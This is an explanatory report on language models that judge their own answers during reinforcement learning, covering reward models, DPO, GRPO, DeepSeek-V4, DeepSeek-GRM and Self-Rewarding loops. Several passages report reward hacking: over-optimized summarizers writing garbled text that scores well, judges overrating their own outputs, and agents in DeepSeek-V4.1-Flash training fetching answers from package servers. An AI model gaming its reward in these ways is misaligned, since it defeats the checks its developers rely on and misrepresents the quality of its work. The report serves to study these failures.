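# Language models that act as their own reward model

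## How human feedback becomes a reward, and what changes when the model is its own judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The scorer is usually a second neural network, which engineers train beforehand on many thousands of human comparisons of answers. A newer method replaces this second network with the language model itself, which reasons in text about each of its answers before giving it a reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method for the models it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

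Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy writes answers. RLHF is only one part of its training today. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the work that follows a model's initial training on text into imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test, such as a match with a known answer or a passed unit test, and needs no judge. But no rule can grade a condolence letter or a meeting summary, so a person or a model has to read the answer and decide how good it is.

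### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that much later work starts from. The OpenAI team began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but followed instructions poorly. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking contains a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. Each comparison is a preference label, a record that someone preferred one answer to the other.

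The team used the rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a scalar reward model. This is a language model whose final layer, used to pick the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the last step, the policy wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted the policy towards answers that scored well.

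People supplied comparisons, though, and the reward model has to supply scores. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula yields 0.73, meaning that about 73 out of 100 labelers should pick A. If the labeler picked A, the training loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the weights change a little. If the labeler picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the weights change more, lowering A's score and raising B's. Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same result, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

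The formula also allows for disagreement, which is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors who had supplied the training labels, and 69.6% of the choices made by other contractors.

### What the reward model costs, and how it fails

Collecting labels is the most visible expense. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an earlier project, on summaries alone, for which the company hired about 80 contractors, built them a website, answered their questions in a chat room and held one-on-one video calls. The reward model also has to be trained, stored and run beside the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even for a policy with 175 billion, because it saved computing power and because training a 175-billion-parameter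 reward model could be unstable.

A reward model also needs updating, because it was trained on a certain range of answers and the policy starts to produce answers outside that range as soon as training works. Developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model and continue training, but this means paying for labels again.

Without that upkeep, and to some extent even with it, training runs into reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward without raising the quality that the reward was meant to measure. OpenAI deliberately produced an example by training summarizers harder and harder against a fixed reward model. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, the over-trained policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and the rest was worse.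 The reward model gave such text high scores because nothing like it had appeared among the comparisons it was trained on.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing against an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against those. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true score, given by the fixed model, first rose and then fell, while its score from the model it was optimized against kept rising. The usual way to limit this is to train the policy to maximize the reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have shifted, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

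The safe distance depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K reaches log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks reward hacking. Doubling the safe distance therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The curve fit the paper's experiments closely, but the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which is more consistent than people are.

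### A judge that writes

A generative reward model is a language model that judges by writing text, usually some reasoning followed by a score or a choice. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) shows one judging two answers to a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A reads "Dolphin and shark." Answer B reads "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." A scalar reward model would return a number for each answer without giving reasons.

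Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, compared the two answers without any special training as a judge. It considered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, credited B with the fuller list, and picked B. A version that Mahan and colleagues had trained on preference labels wrote that A lacked depth but that B named three animals when the user had asked for two, and it picked A. A reader can see from the written reasoning where the untrained judge went wrong, although such reasoning may not accurately record how a model reached its choice. A rubric (a written list of criteria) would also have helped, because B would have failed a first criterion of "names exactly two species".

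The same model can also score answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. It reads the request and answer A, writes a critique, and ends with a score, such as 8 out of 10. It then does the same for B in a fresh prompt and might give it a 6. *IRPM* (2026) treats the critique and the score as two random draws, with the score depending on the critique, so the same answer may get an 8 on one reading and a 7 on the next. Recording the score can also introduce errors. In the single-score setup of *RMGAP* (2026), a program searches the judge's text for a number from 1 to 10 and enters a 5 after three failed attempts.

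Scoring G answers to one prompt individually takes G judgments, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out for reward models that judge images. The gap grows with the number of answers, from 4 judgments against 6 for four answers to 16 against 120 for sixteen.

Most algorithms also need pairwise verdicts converted into numbers. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) counts wins, so an answer that beats all three rivals in a group of four gets the top reward. Verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method therefore runs each comparison several times and overrides the verdicts with the weakest majorities until the answers can be ranked. The older approach used the probability that the judge assigned to the letter "A". This works badly when the judge writes out its reasoning first, presumably because the reasoning has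 already settled the choice and the probability adds little information. Switching to rewards based on rankings raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

Judges of this kind have known biases, including position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. Swapping the answers and asking again tests for this bias, since a sound verdict doesn't depend on their order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reports that the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, which will often be the case when the same policy wrote both.

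Length bias, the tendency to favor longer answers whatever their quality, predates machine judges. OpenAI's labelers preferred longer summaries, and the policies trained on their preferences drifted to the maximum permitted length. After correcting for length, the researchers found that their larger model beat human-written summaries in 65% of comparisons, down from 70%.

Writing out principles and critiques may make a judge harder to fool. In one example from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a judge that did this avoided an error that a scalar reward model made. In another, the judge that wrote critiques failed because the criteria called for real-time data that it could not assess. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often either failure happens.

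### From verdicts to changed weights

Two algorithms recur in work on self-judging. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, with no reward model in between. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective with the distance penalty and worked out what its best policy looks like. In that policy, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes the answer than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry looks only at gaps, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

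loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π(w) is the probability the policy gives to w for that prompt, π₀(w) is the starting model's probability, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as before. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected one less likely, and training pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy still has the wrong way round. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of w and halved that of l, the loss is 0.63.

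DPO still needs preference labels, but its formula is the same whether a person or the policy chooses the preferred response w and the rejected response l. Training without a separate reward model also doesn't eliminate reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents over-optimization in DPO and related methods, which persisted after a correction for length.

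Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, uses a reward for each answer. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers have rewards of 9, 7, 5 and 3, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero in this case.

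Because of this arithmetic, only some of a judge's faults matter. Scoring every answer two points too high does no harm, since subtracting the mean removes the error, but scoring only long answers two points too high does harm at every step. The division also removes information about how large the differences between scores were. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8 give the last answer an advantage of +1.73, and so do scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10. A slight, arbitrary preference among four nearly equal answers can therefore count as much as a large difference in quality.

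### Four arrangements under one name

Some methods that sound like self-judging compute a reward without having a model read an answer and write a verdict on it, so they fall outside this report's subject. Pan and colleagues list several under "self-reward". With majority voting, a model answers a question many times and the reward goes to answers that match the most common result. With token confidence, the reward rises with the probability that the model gave to its own words. DPO also computes its reward from probabilities, as a ratio, though its paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

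The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments of open-ended answers as feedback, with voting to improve them. Voting over six judgments raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests agreement with reference preferences, from 87.0% to 89.6%.

Even when a model does write verdicts, "self-judging" can refer to any of four arrangements, which differ in what happens to the judge while the policy trains.

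| Arrangement | The judge's weights during training | Training in how to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judge | Belong to another model, usually fixed | Beforehand, if at all |
| Frozen copy of the policy | Fixed at the moment of copying | None during the run |
| Shared weights, trained only to answer | Change with every update to the policy | None; judging shifts as a side effect |
| Shared weights, trained to answer and to judge | Change with every update to the policy | Alongside answering |

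Using a separate judge is not self-judging in the strict sense, even when the judge comes from the same model family as the policy. It may reduce the need for human labels, but it still requires a second network. Using a frozen copy of the policy avoids the work of building a judge and gives training a stable target. But like a scalar reward model, the copy becomes outdated as the policy changes, and the policy may find answers that the copy overrates.

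When the policy and the judge share weights, no second set is needed, and the judge can improve from whatever the policy learns. But the reward is no longer fixed, because every update to the policy also changes the judge's weights. An update that makes answers longer may also change how the model rates length, and if training covers only answering, there are no labels to correct the ratings.

In all three forms of self-judging, the writer and judge can also share mistakes, a risk that a separate judge at least reduces. If the weights encode a wrong date, the model is likely to write that date in its answer and then accept it when judging. The model may also show self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above their quality as measured by an independent standard.

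When the same model answers and judges, its judgments change as training updates its weights. Training it to judge as well as to answer is meant to keep those judgments accurate, but this again requires some outside signal, such as human labels or problems with known answers. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* applies reinforcement learning to the judging itself, uses rubrics for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and keeps a small set of human annotations.

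## DeepSeek-V4: the trained model serves as its own reward model

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's technical report, spends one paragraph on rewarding answers that are hard to check. DeepSeek used rules or test cases wherever they could check an answer. For all other tasks, it stopped using scalar reward models, assembled training data with rubrics, and had a generative reward model score the policy's answers.

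DeepSeek-V4's policy network is also its judge. DeepSeek writes that "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", where the actor is the policy and GRM stands for generative reward model. The company also applied reinforcement learning to the judging, so the same weights learned both to answer and to judge. The judge therefore changes as the policy is trained.

DeepSeek expects the model to apply the reasoning it learned for answering to its verdicts too, which should make the scores robust. It also reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which it attributes to the model generalizing from those few to other tasks. DeepSeek's paragraph on this gives no figures and does not name the method that V4's approach outperformed. It is also unclear whether the annotators compared answers, scored them or corrected the model's verdicts, and who wrote the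 rubrics. If people wrote a rubric for every prompt, DeepSeek replaced some preference labeling with another kind of human work.

### Specialists first, then one model

The judging takes place in the first half of V4's post-training, which follows the initial training on text. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist learned to imitate good examples from its field and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with their own length penalties.

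In the second half, DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into a single model by on-policy distillation. The merged model, called the student, writes an answer itself. At each token (a word or piece of a word), training compares the student's probabilities for what comes next with those of a specialist, called the teacher, and pulls them closer together. The loss adds up the KL divergences from the teachers, each with a weight wᵢ:

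loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

Suppose only two tokens could come next, and the student gives each a probability of 50% while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, the divergence drops to 0.04. Earlier versions of this method usually estimated the divergence from the one token the student had picked, which takes little compute but is noisy. DeepSeek compared the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, more than 100,000, and found that training was more stable.

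This loss contains no reward, so the phrase "its own reward model" fits the specialists better than the released model, which learned its final behavior by matching them. This is an inference from where the report describes the reward method. Distillation ends the loop in which a model learns from its own scores, but it doesn't undo what the loop taught. If a specialist learned to write answers that it overrates, the student will learn to write them too.

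The report also leaves open how many judges there were. Its introduction refers to reward models, in the plural, "tailored to specific success criteria", which could mean one judge per specialist or a mixture of rules, tests and a single judge. "Joint optimization" of answering and judging could mean either that the latest weights produced each score or that DeepSeek periodically copied the weights into the judge.

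### What the published results can support

The post-training chapter and conclusions of the DeepSeek-V4 report don't include a direct test of the method. Such a test would involve training two copies of the same model, one with the shared judge and one with a scalar reward model or a separate judge, and comparing them. The chapter and conclusions also don't give the number of human annotations, the judge's accuracy, or what the model was rewarded for when it judged.

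The closest thing to evidence is the finished model's performance on tasks without a checkable answer. In DeepSeek's own comparisons of everyday Chinese writing, V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% of the time and lost 34.1%. In creative writing, it won 77.5% of the comparisons on quality and 60.0% on following instructions. But on the hardest writing prompts, it lost to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9% to 52.0%.

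DeepSeek also gave 30 professional tasks in Chinese to V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and had people rate the results blind. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time. It did best on completing the task and on content, was slightly behind on following instructions, and was weaker at condensing long texts. These results are good for a model trained without a scalar reward model, and they make it unlikely that the reward method failed badly. But V4 also had new training data, a new architecture and a new way of merging specialists, so nobody can tell from the results how much the judge contributed.

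The official model card (DeepSeek, 2026) has no figures for preference labels and no description of a reward model. DeepSeek explains in the card that its researchers produce question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may draw on user input.

In September 2026 DeepSeek released a smaller model and a second technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). According to the report, post-training stayed within the practice established for V4, now with more than 40 teachers in the final distillation. The self-judging method is therefore probably still in use, though DeepSeek doesn't mention it in its account of post-training. The company credits essentially all of the gains to better synthetic tasks and environments, most of them built so that a program can verify the outcome. It also trained the model to construct such tasks, with rewards for difficulty and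 correctness. V4.1-Flash's scores on coding and agent benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well it judges writing that a program can't verify, such as a condolence letter.

### DeepSeek's earlier rewards

The V4 method has precedents at the company, though they conflict. In 2024, DeepSeek-V3 supplied feedback on its own open-ended answers, with voting to make its verdicts more consistent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows that six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.8% to 82.6% on difficult chat and from 84.3% to 89.2% on reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%. Voting can correct a verdict that varies from one reading to the next, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

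A month later, with DeepSeek-R1, the company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, directly from V3's base model, without example answers. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, quotes DeepSeek's reason for this choice: a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. Using only these rule-based rewards, R1-Zero improved its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

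The R1 team had also tried to reward individual steps of reasoning. It gave up because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and the correctness of intermediate steps was hard to judge. The team thought a model that scored the steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking, and keeping that model up to date would have required a separate retraining pipeline.

Those objections also apply to V4, since a judge that writes its verdicts is still a neural network that the policy can learn to exploit. V4's design answers some of them by keeping rules wherever they work and by training the judge together with the policy, which removes the separate pipeline. It is still unclear whether training them together also improves the judge fast enough to keep the policy from exploiting it. Rules can be exploited too. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking,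 and some obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages.

The rubrics also predate V4. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used a generative reward model for general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek then adapted V3.2's training pipeline to produce the V4 specialists.

### DeepSeek-GRM: a separate judge with a published recipe

The company has only once described in detail how it trained a judge for general tasks, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, an April 2025 paper written with researchers at Tsinghua University. The judge, DeepSeek-GRM, is a separate model, and its main version started from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. It reads a request together with all the candidate answers, writes down the principles a good answer should meet, critiques the answers against them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

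The researchers chose this format because they wanted a model that judges better when given more computing power. A scalar reward model normally returns the same number for the same answer, so running it again doesn't help. A judge that picks the better of two answers can usefully be run again, but it has trouble with a single answer or a large group of answers.

The researchers first tested whether principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, untrained Gemma picked the right answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. The researchers then had GPT-4o write principles and kept only those that had led to the correct verdict. With these, Gemma reached 68.0%. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles (76.1% without, 75.9% with) and a little from the filtered ones (77.8%). Because the filter relied on knowing the right answer,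 the filtered results show what a judge could do with good principles, not what it could do unaided. The training was meant to get the judge to write principles of that quality itself. The method, called Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages.

The first is rejective fine-tuning. A model judges each set of answers several times, and the researchers keep a judgment only if it gave the highest score to the answer labeled as best. They discard sets that the model judged correctly every time, because these are too easy to teach it anything. For sets that the model rarely gets right, they can reveal the best answer in the prompt and have the model judge the set once more. With the answer revealed, the model sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The researchers then train the model to imitate the judgments they kept.

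The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, and here the judge is the model in training. For a set of two or more answers, the reward follows a simple rule:

reward = +1 if the labeled best answer gets the highest score, with no tie; otherwise −1

For a single answer, the judge earns +1 if its score equals the label. Suppose the judge evaluates the same three answers four times and picks the labeled winner three times. The rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. Training makes the principles and critiques behind the failed judgment less likely. No one has to grade the critiques, but the method still needs preference data to supply the labels. The researchers used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, rather than a formatting reward, to keep the output correctly formatted and to prevent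 severe biases.

The trained judge can read the same answers many times, in shuffled order, and write new principles each time. Adding up the scores gives a finer scale. With eight readings, the total can reach 80, so two answers that both got an 8 on one reading might end up with totals of 61 and 58.

Because some readings go wrong, the researchers also trained a meta reward model, which uses the principles and critique from a reading to estimate whether its verdict is correct. In the main setup, only the half of the readings that this model rates highest counts toward the total. The meta reward model is a scalar reward model, so the most accurate version of DeepSeek-GRM still needed the kind of network that V4 later did without.

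### How accurately DeepSeek-GRM judged

The researchers tested the judge on sets of answers in which the best one was already known. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The scalar model started from the same Gemma model as the judge and used the same training data where the formats allowed. PPE has one part on preferences and another on tasks with verifiable answers.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, verifiable tasks | RMB | Average |
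|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one reading | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 readings | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 readings and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

With one reading, DeepSeek-GRM beat the scalar model by 1.3 points on average, but this depended on the choice of benchmarks. The scalar model did better on both parts of PPE, and without RMB it would have had the higher average, 72.2 to 70.2. The researchers emphasize that their judge performed more evenly across domains. That is fair, and evenness probably matters more for a reward that has to cover every kind of request. The scalar model's largest lead was on verifiable tasks, where a developer can often use a rule instead of a judge.

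The benefit of repeated reading also depends on the baseline. The paper reports that 32 readings gained 3.1 points over a single reading with some randomness in the wording. That single reading scored 67.9, but one in which the judge always took its most likely next token scored 69.9, which reduces the gain to 1.1 points. Filtering with the meta reward model added another 1.8 points. To get the full benefit in a training run, a developer would have to generate 32 written judgments of every group of answers.

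The researchers also tested the recipe with parts removed. Without self-written principles, the average fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Reinforcement learning without the imitation of filtered judgments raised a judge's score from 66.1 to 68.7, about the same as imitation without reinforcement learning (68.8). Without general instruction data, which is unrelated to judging, the score fell to 63.3. This last result offers some support for V4's design, because a model that keeps learning to answer requests also keeps practicing the general skills that judging seems to need.

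Another result fits less well with DeepSeek's claims for V4. On 300 RewardBench examples, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, was a worse judge than a 236-billion-parameter model that had gone through only the first stage of the recipe. R1's skill at mathematics did not make it a good general judge. V4's specialists were trained to judge, so the result doesn't refute the claim that reasoning ability carries over to judging, but it suggests that much of their skill as judges comes from that training.

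### How much of the recipe V4 uses

All these tests measured agreement with known labels on a fixed set of answers. The researchers left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work. DeepSeek did put a judge inside V4's training loop, but published much less about it.

| | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's weights | A separate model | The policy's own |
| Criteria | Principles that the judge writes for each case | Rubrics in the training data |
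| Reward for judging | +1 or −1, by agreement with a label | No details |
| Readings per verdict | 1 to 32 | No details |
| Human labels | Preference datasets | A "minimal" set, no count |

The simplest guess is that V4's judge earned its reward in much the same way, by agreeing with human annotations. That would explain why DeepSeek still needed some annotations, and why a small number could be enough, because the judge can attempt the same labeled case many times and learn from each attempt. The judge could also have practiced on problems with known answers, where its verdicts are easy to check, and DeepSeek had already rewarded a model for grading its proofs accurately in DeepSeekMath-V2. The report doesn't confirm any of these explanations.

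If V4 did inherit the +1 and −1 rule, the judge's reward would depend only on which answer it scores highest, while GRPO uses every score in the group to train the policy. Suppose the labels mark the first of four answers as best. The judge would receive +1 whether it scored them 9, 8, 2 and 1 or 9, 2, 8 and 1, but the second answer's advantage in training the policy would be +0.85 in the first case and −0.85 in the second. A judge could therefore receive +1 every time and still push the policy in the wrong direction on most of its answers. Rubrics may reduce the problem, since each criterion applies to each answer separately.

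Because V4 uses the same weights for the model and its judge, the judge changes during training, a difficulty that did not arise for DeepSeek-GRM. The human annotations, however many there were, would have had to keep this changing judge accurate, even on the much larger number of prompts that no person had looked at. DeepSeek's results suggest that this worked well enough to produce a strong model. Smaller experiments, URPO and SERL, have directly examined whether one model in both roles does better than two separate ones.

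## Self-Rewarding Language Models and Meta-Rewarding

Language models were judging their own answers during training more than two years before DeepSeek-V4. A team from Meta and New York University described the best-known early version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They argued that a frozen reward model is limited by the human preferences it learned from, while a judge that shares the policy's weights might improve along with the policy. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already replaced some human labels with a model's feedback in 2022, but it used that feedback to train a separate reward model that then stayed fixed.

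### The loop of January 2024

The policy was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The team first trained it to imitate 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, using only answers that people had ranked highest.

The model also needed examples of judging. Open Assistant has several ranked answers to each question, but no scores or reasons. So the researchers had the newly trained model write a justification and a score for each answer, and they kept its judgments only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also threw out some judgments with the most common score, a 4. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing. Training on both the answers and the judgments produced the first model in the series, M1.

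Each round of self-training then went as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples, six of them from the human data. Filters removed near-duplicates.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model judged each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair. If the two averages were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
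5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the result was the model for the next round.

The team trained M2 on 3,964 preference pairs labeled by M1, then trained M3, the final model, on 6,942 pairs labeled by M2. Researchers call this repeated process iterative DPO. One fixed set of weights labels all the pairs in a round, and the new weights start judging only in the next round.

Using the judging prompt, the model writes a short justification and a score that is the sum of five separate points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, one for covering a substantial part of the question, one for answering its basic elements usefully, one for being clear, well organized and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and one for being expert with nothing superfluous. With this prompt, the model trained only on answers ordered pairs the same way people did 65.1% of the time. That fell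 to 26.6% with a prompt that described the five scores as separate categories, where the model's rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the human ones.

Suppose the new prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | None |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | None |
| C | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | Preferred |
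| D | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | Rejected |

DPO would make C more likely and D less likely. A and C tie on the second and third readings, and only the average separates them.

### What improved, and what did not

AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Trained on answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
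| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

M3's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, which was impressive at the time. But while the win rate doubled, the answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have contributed to the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and again found that later models had a larger advantage over the one trained only on answers. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, though the sample was small and the raters were the researchers.

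More of the judge's improvement came from human data than the team's emphasis on self-improvement suggests. Adding the judging examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings, raised agreement by 13.6 points. The two rounds of self-training together added 3.0 points, some of which may be chance because the test set was so small. Still, the judge did not get worse, even though the new training pairs contained no judging examples. The team's explanation is that judging is an instruction-following task, so the model judges better as it gets better at following instructions.

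In another experiment, the team left out the judging examples. The model then often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give tended towards 4, so the first round produced only 541 usable pairs and the second 429. The resulting models performed far worse than M2 and M3. The researchers also tried training on 11,254 answers with a perfect score and no rejected answers, but found no improvement, so the loop seems to need the contrast between good and bad answers.

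Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning only rose from 3.93 for the model trained on answers to 4.17 for M3, while the average for the other categories went up from 8.60 to 9.10. During self-training, accuracy fell on GSM8K, and it fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions. The team thought that the loop mostly helped the model make better use of what it already knew, and that the Open Assistant prompts contained too little reasoning. A model that can't solve a problem also often can't tell which of its four solutions is right. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve mathematical ability by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

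### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgments

After the first stage, nothing in the loop trained the model to judge. Six months later, a group including several of the same researchers tried to fix this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). In their method, one model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller but newer model, and gave it the judging examples from the earlier project. They then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, with no further human labels.

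For every prompt, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one 11 times, for a total of about 385,000 judgments per round. The average score decided which answers to use for training, as before. To get training data for judging, the researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge saw the prompt, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments, wrote out its reasoning, and chose the more accurate judgment. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compared each pair in both orders so the researchers could test for position bias.

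If the judgment shown first won 60% of the time overall, a win in first place counted for 0.4 and a win in second place for 0.6. The researchers calculated a rating for each judgment from these weighted wins using the Bradley-Terry formula, which also turns human comparisons into scores. They paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one as a preference pair, then used DPO to train the model on pairs of judgments and pairs of answers together.

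The group also changed how it chose answers, because picking the highest-scoring one had made answers longer and longer. A setting called ρ defines how close to the top or bottom score an answer must be to count as equally good or bad. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.3. The shortest answer scoring from 4.5 to 4.8 becomes the preferred answer, and the longest scoring from 3.8 to 4.1 becomes the rejected one. The average answer grew from 1,943 characters before the first round to 2,003 after the fourth.

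To isolate the effect of training the judge, Wu and colleagues also ran the original self-rewarding loop with the new length control. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2 and are statistically corrected for length.

| | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, Self-Rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
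| Judge's agreement with people, Self-Rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Judge's agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The original Llama model had a win rate of 22.9%, and Meta-Rewarding raised it by 16.5 points. Most of that gain did not require training the judge, since the simpler loop gained 12.6 points without doing so. The two methods scored nearly the same after round 3, and Meta-Rewarding took a clear lead only in round 4. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, Meta-Rewarding reached 29.1% and the simpler loop peaked at 28.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

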